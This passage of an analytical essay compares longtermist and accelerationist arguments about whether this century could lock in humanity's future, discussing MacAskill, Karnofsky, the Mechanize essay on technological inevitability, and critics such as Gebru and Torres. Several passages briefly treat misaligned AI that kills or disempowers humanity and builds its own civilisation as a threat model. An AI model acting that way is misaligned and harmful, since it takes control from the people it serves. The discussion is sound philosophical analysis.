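By 2025 MacAskill had largely abandoned his doubts. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, he described two ways of forecasting. Forecasters can start from broad historical trends and assume that the present is ordinary, or they can examine the forces at work and follow them even to strange conclusions. Since writing about the hinge, he had informally compared the two methods' records on COVID-19, its vaccines, solar power and AI, and thought the second had consistently done better.

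He wished he had kept score more formally, and he noted that elite forecasters did not share many of his new views. A good record on vaccines and solar panels is also evidence only of skill at predicting events a few years away. It gives some reason to trust these forecasters on when AGI will arrive, but almost none on whether an institution could last a million years.

He also gives an argument that does not depend on anyone's record. Spending on AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress towards AGI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, will begin within ten years.

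His separate estimate, that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, is easy to misread because it fits very different scenarios. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds. Events before 2100 could reduce the expected variance by a third in at least two ways. They might have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise change nothing, in which case this century will probably leave the odds at 50–50. Or they might be certain to shift the odds to about 79–21, one way or the other, which would have a lasting effect without settling the outcome.

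On either reading, two-thirds of the variance remains after 2100, so the claim is much weaker than the headline "set in stone". This century would still be extraordinary. If civilisation lasted a million years and its prospects were settled at an even pace, each century would account for 0.01% of the variance. MacAskill's figure for this century is over 3,000 times as large.

The figure is compatible with some of his earlier scepticism, since a later century could settle the remaining two-thirds and be the real hinge. It also doesn't measure how much anyone can control, because some of the fall could come from luck, such as which laboratory makes a discovery first.

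### The most important century without lock-in

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based his case for this century's importance on AI that could automate scientific research. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he asks how much of that case would remain if lock-in were impossible. He still expects such AI to produce a world run by digital people (computer simulations of human minds) or by misaligned AI. In his view, this century would be humanity's last chance to shape that handover, even if billions of unpredictable years followed.

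This makes his position easier to defend than MacAskill's, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. An irreversible handover calls for care even if nobody can predict its effects a million years later. But in that case, nobody can claim that a better handover would improve most of the future.

Karnofsky still thinks lock-in is a real possibility, partly because an open society keeps getting new chances to close itself, as *AGI and Lock-in* also argues. Digital people might also think much faster than we do, so much of their history could fit into the rest of this century. If they ran 100 times as fast, 50 calendar years would hold 5,000 years of their politics. With a 0.1% chance of lock-in per year of their time, the total chance would be over 99%, compared with about 5% at human speed. That speed would also give them 100 times as many chances to escape from any arrangement that wasn't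 fully permanent.

He sorts long-run futures into three kinds. Governments might lock in whatever features of their societies they like. Military competition might fill the galaxy with beings that are aggressive, productive and do little except strive for resources. Or people might deliberately preserve a world that stays free, varied and unpredictable. If all three are possible and this century determines which one happens, he argues, then even the open future would be open because of decisions made now.

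Jezos and bayeslord hope for something close to the competitive future. They welcome a process in which more adaptive systems replace less adaptive ones, and they see it as the opposite of stasis. In Karnofsky's view, competition could also make the future predictable, with selection, rather than a ruler, determining the outcome. He and an accelerationist could therefore fully agree about where competition leads but disagree about whether anything had been lost.

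### If only extinction lasts

Some longtermists accept that extinction is irreversible but not that a change in values is. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* presents existential catastrophes as a clear case of present actions having effects that persist. Tarsney's model gives reasons to expect the effects of reforms to fade sooner.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andreas Mogensen told MacAskill that extinction is permanent, but that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions seem likely to fade unless some later event locks them in. MacAskill mostly agreed about the mechanism. He expects most of the long-run effect of today's reforms to be indirect. A law on the rights of digital minds, for example, would matter mainly by influencing a later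 decision that did last.

MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. The estimates depend partly on what counts as extinction. MacAskill gave a 1% to 5% chance that this century brings a point of no return after which intelligent life from Earth dies out for good. His co-author Fin Moorhouse put the chance of literal extinction of such life this century well below 1%, because he counts surviving AI as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for an AI pause, put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium, and he doesn't think the AI that replaced us would matter morally.

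In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people who want to prevent AI takeover for the sake of the far future are already making a judgement about the quality of that future. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so they must believe that a human civilisation would be better and that the difference would last. They therefore can't consistently dismiss every other such judgement as hopeless, including one about whether the United States or China should lead.

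The argument works well against anyone who says that only survival can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that all these judgements are equally reliable. The gap between humans and an unfamiliar machine could easily be larger and last longer than the gap between two human governments.

*Surely "lock-in" implies stability and persistence?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a civilisation spread across space might last while its good norms did not. If it moved unpredictably between excellent and terrible conditions and spent equal time in each, its expected value could be close to zero. Preventing extinction would then have a permanent effect but little expected benefit. People who prioritise preventing extinction therefore have to believe that surviving civilisations are good on average.

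### If nobody can stop progress

Accelerationists have a different problem. If thermodynamics guarantees progress, as some e/acc writing implies, nobody needs to fear that regulators will end it.

*The future of AI is already written* makes the most careful argument from inevitability. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so Barnett and his co-authors think people discover technologies in a roughly fixed order and don't really choose them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The essay also compares Spain with the Aztec empire, which had irrigated farms, cities built on grids, tax officials and currency despite having developed separately for over 10,000 years.

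Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that no single inventor matters much. But Hall and Héroult worked in countries that let them experiment, so their example isn't evidence of what happens when every government forbids the work. The comparison with the Aztecs shows how much societies can differ. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there seems to have built carts, and nobody smelted iron. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it did in Mesoamerica. The order of inventions may be roughly fixed, but their timing can differ by enough to matter.

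Barnett and colleagues attribute successful bans to the availability of substitutes. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas could largely replace it. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so states built them despite efforts to stop them. Britain outlawed exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption collapsed within about five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues consider human cloning a possible exception, but think it proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

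AI has no obvious substitute, which is a serious reason to expect a ban on it to fail. But nuclear weapons are a less helpful example than the essay suggests. Eight decades after their invention, only nine countries have them, although many others could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. Alliances and treaties kept most of the world from adopting a technology with overwhelming military power.

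### What a fixed direction leaves to fear

The best way to reconcile a belief in inevitable progress with a fear of regulators is to say that the direction of technology is fixed but its timing is not. Barnett and colleagues take this view, writing that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable". They also expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Matthew Barnett's 2023 warning about AI restrictions is consistent with this view because it was also about delay. Someone who thinks progress is inevitable can consistently believe that slowing it would be a disaster, but not that regulators might stop it forever.

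Where progress happens may also be undecided. Many accelerationists worry that China will build AI first if the United States restricts it. This is a fear about something permanent only if it matters forever who builds it first, as MacAskill argues about the two countries. An accelerationist who relies on that argument has adopted the longtermist fear of value lock-in and no longer needs to appeal to stagnation.

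A world government could still make stagnation permanent. Barnett and colleagues expect bans to fail mainly because a country that rejects AI would fall far behind the others, and a world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Progress might therefore be inevitable only while rival countries exist. This position is consistent, and it would explain why Thiel concentrates on a one-world state. But it supports a fear of permanent stagnation only under a world government that is hostile to AI and never loses power or changes its mind.

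It also concedes that people have a choice. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the Mechanize essay ignores how collective agency could change. He argues that humanity coordinates badly now, but that a civilisation that learned to act deliberately could choose among possible technologies. Thiel dreads such coordination, but both men think it is possible.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, defends a more modest form of control, in which people develop some technologies before others. This requires no world government. If he is right, a society that cannot renounce a powerful weapon forever might still develop a defence against it first, which could determine whether the society survives.

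Even complete technological determinism would leave open who benefits. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of determinism and gives that as the reason to worry about AI. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, nothing guarantees that the citizens will live well. The Mechanize essay ends by saying that "we should be glad" about full automation, but its evidence about telephones and aluminium gives no reason to expect rulers to be kind. Two countries could have identical machines and treat their people very differently, so determinism would also leave open whose values last.

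### Is the glass still molten?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares history to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon cool. His model is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of competing philosophies that ended with a much more rigid culture. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period.

Schliesser replies on Crooked Timber that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is. MacAskill also describes the present as homogeneous and dominated by a single global culture, which fits poorly with the idea that the present is unusually open. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, and Schliesser suspects that the absence of an empire helped them. According to traditional accounts, Li Si, the minister who had urged the king of Qin to unite China, later proposed burning the rival schools' books, which supports Schliesser's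 suspicion.

Without a way to measure how easily society can change, nobody can say whether it is becoming harder to change. But the claim that its values might become permanent doesn't require society to be unusually easy to change today. If AGI would let whoever holds power fix their values, a society that already changes little could stop changing completely, with less variety to preserve.

Schliesser also objects that technology doesn't inherently make values more uniform, and gives the example of writing, which greatly increased the number of ideas people could express. He is right about technology in general, but an AI system built to enforce one constitution would be different, because its owners would have designed it to prevent variety.

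He objects most sharply to the condition in *AGI and Lock-in* that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a permanent institution. He considers this assumption utopian because it amounts to near world peace. But the paper uses the condition to show that lock-in would be feasible, and a country far ahead in AI might not need anyone else's agreement.

Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, argues that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without its consent by trying to influence which values guide the future. In the forum debate, Tyler John, a researcher inside the movement, said that attempts to improve the long-run future are long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical, oversimplified and roughly his own. This is a serious objection to some longtermist projects, but it is most serious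 if the irreversibility premise is true, because a power grab whose effects soon faded would do much less harm.

### Critics who see one ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known argument that the two camps belong together. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, they grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements share members and a vision of utopia through AGI, and that this vision descends from twentieth-century eugenics. Torres has separately described e/acc as a close relative of longtermism that differs mainly in its view of how dangerous AGI is.

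Their case is about the group's origins, its shared aims and the harm that pursuing AGI does now, such as discrimination and the concentration of power. They don't treat irreversibility as what unites the group. Someone could accept their whole case and still have no opinion on whether a future tyranny would last.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace current debates to a common source in science fiction. That source is Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity, a moment of rapid change after which machines would either eliminate humanity or serve people who had become like gods. These two outcomes match the most extreme hopes and fears about AI very well, but longtermists also worry about a third, in which human dictators have obedient machines. Tracing these ideas to science fiction also can't settle whether they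 are true.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because they tend to treat it as akin to a separate species. They prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents that controlled it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, applies this to the speed of change. It calls AI transformative but rejects "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will sweep away every obstacle between a new capability and its effects on society. It argues that human and organisational change will set the pace, and that institutions provide stability even though they badly need reform. This challenges Karnofsky on whether advanced AI would change the world very quickly or very much,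 a part of his case that he considers weaker than lock-in.

MacAskill also thinks institutions are slow, but he draws the opposite conclusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima about three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

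Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions delay the changes AI brings, while MacAskill thinks institutions are too slow to keep up with those changes. Each could be right about different technologies. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI can change how it treats patients, so its slowness limits the effect. But a government that is slow to adopt a new weapon is still exposed to it, because an enemy may use it first. Lock-in therefore depends less on how soon AI transforms the average office than on how soon armies and police forces can rely on it. Even if that takes decades, it could still happen before 2100.

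### How much the camps share

The two camps agree most about AI, which both expect to change the world enormously, and probably soon. This belief supports the claim that society could enter an irreversible state this century, but doesn't establish it, because rapid change could continue indefinitely. They agree less about whether such a state is possible. MacAskill expects competition and new inventions to lose their power to unseat rulers, while Andreessen, Jezos and bayeslord expect systems that grow and adapt to outlast static ones.

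They differ most over how much people can choose. Barnett and colleagues think people can choose only the timing of full automation, while MacAskill and Karnofsky think people could shape what kind of civilisation follows. Thiel is the clearest example of an accelerationist who seems to accept the whole premise, and he differs from the longtermists mainly over which irreversible state is more dangerous.

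Some longtermists and accelerationists are closer on speed than their rhetoric suggests. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that advocates of progress typically want economic growth of about 5% or 6% a year. He thought they might accept 10%, which he would welcome too. He wants to slow an intelligence explosion because it could bring growth of 50%, 100% or more.

Two groups could fully accept the irreversibility premise and still hold different ideologies. During the Cold War, many supporters of nuclear deterrence and of disarmament agreed that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but they wanted opposite policies because they disagreed about what made such a war likely.

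A better test is whether both views depend on the premise that a society could become permanent. If none could, MacAskill would lose most of his reason to rank lock-in alongside extinction, but Andreessen's case would be almost unaffected, because he objects even to a temporary delay. Gebru and Torres could still be right that the camps share donors, social circles and intellectual ancestors, even though the two cases for action rest on different premises.
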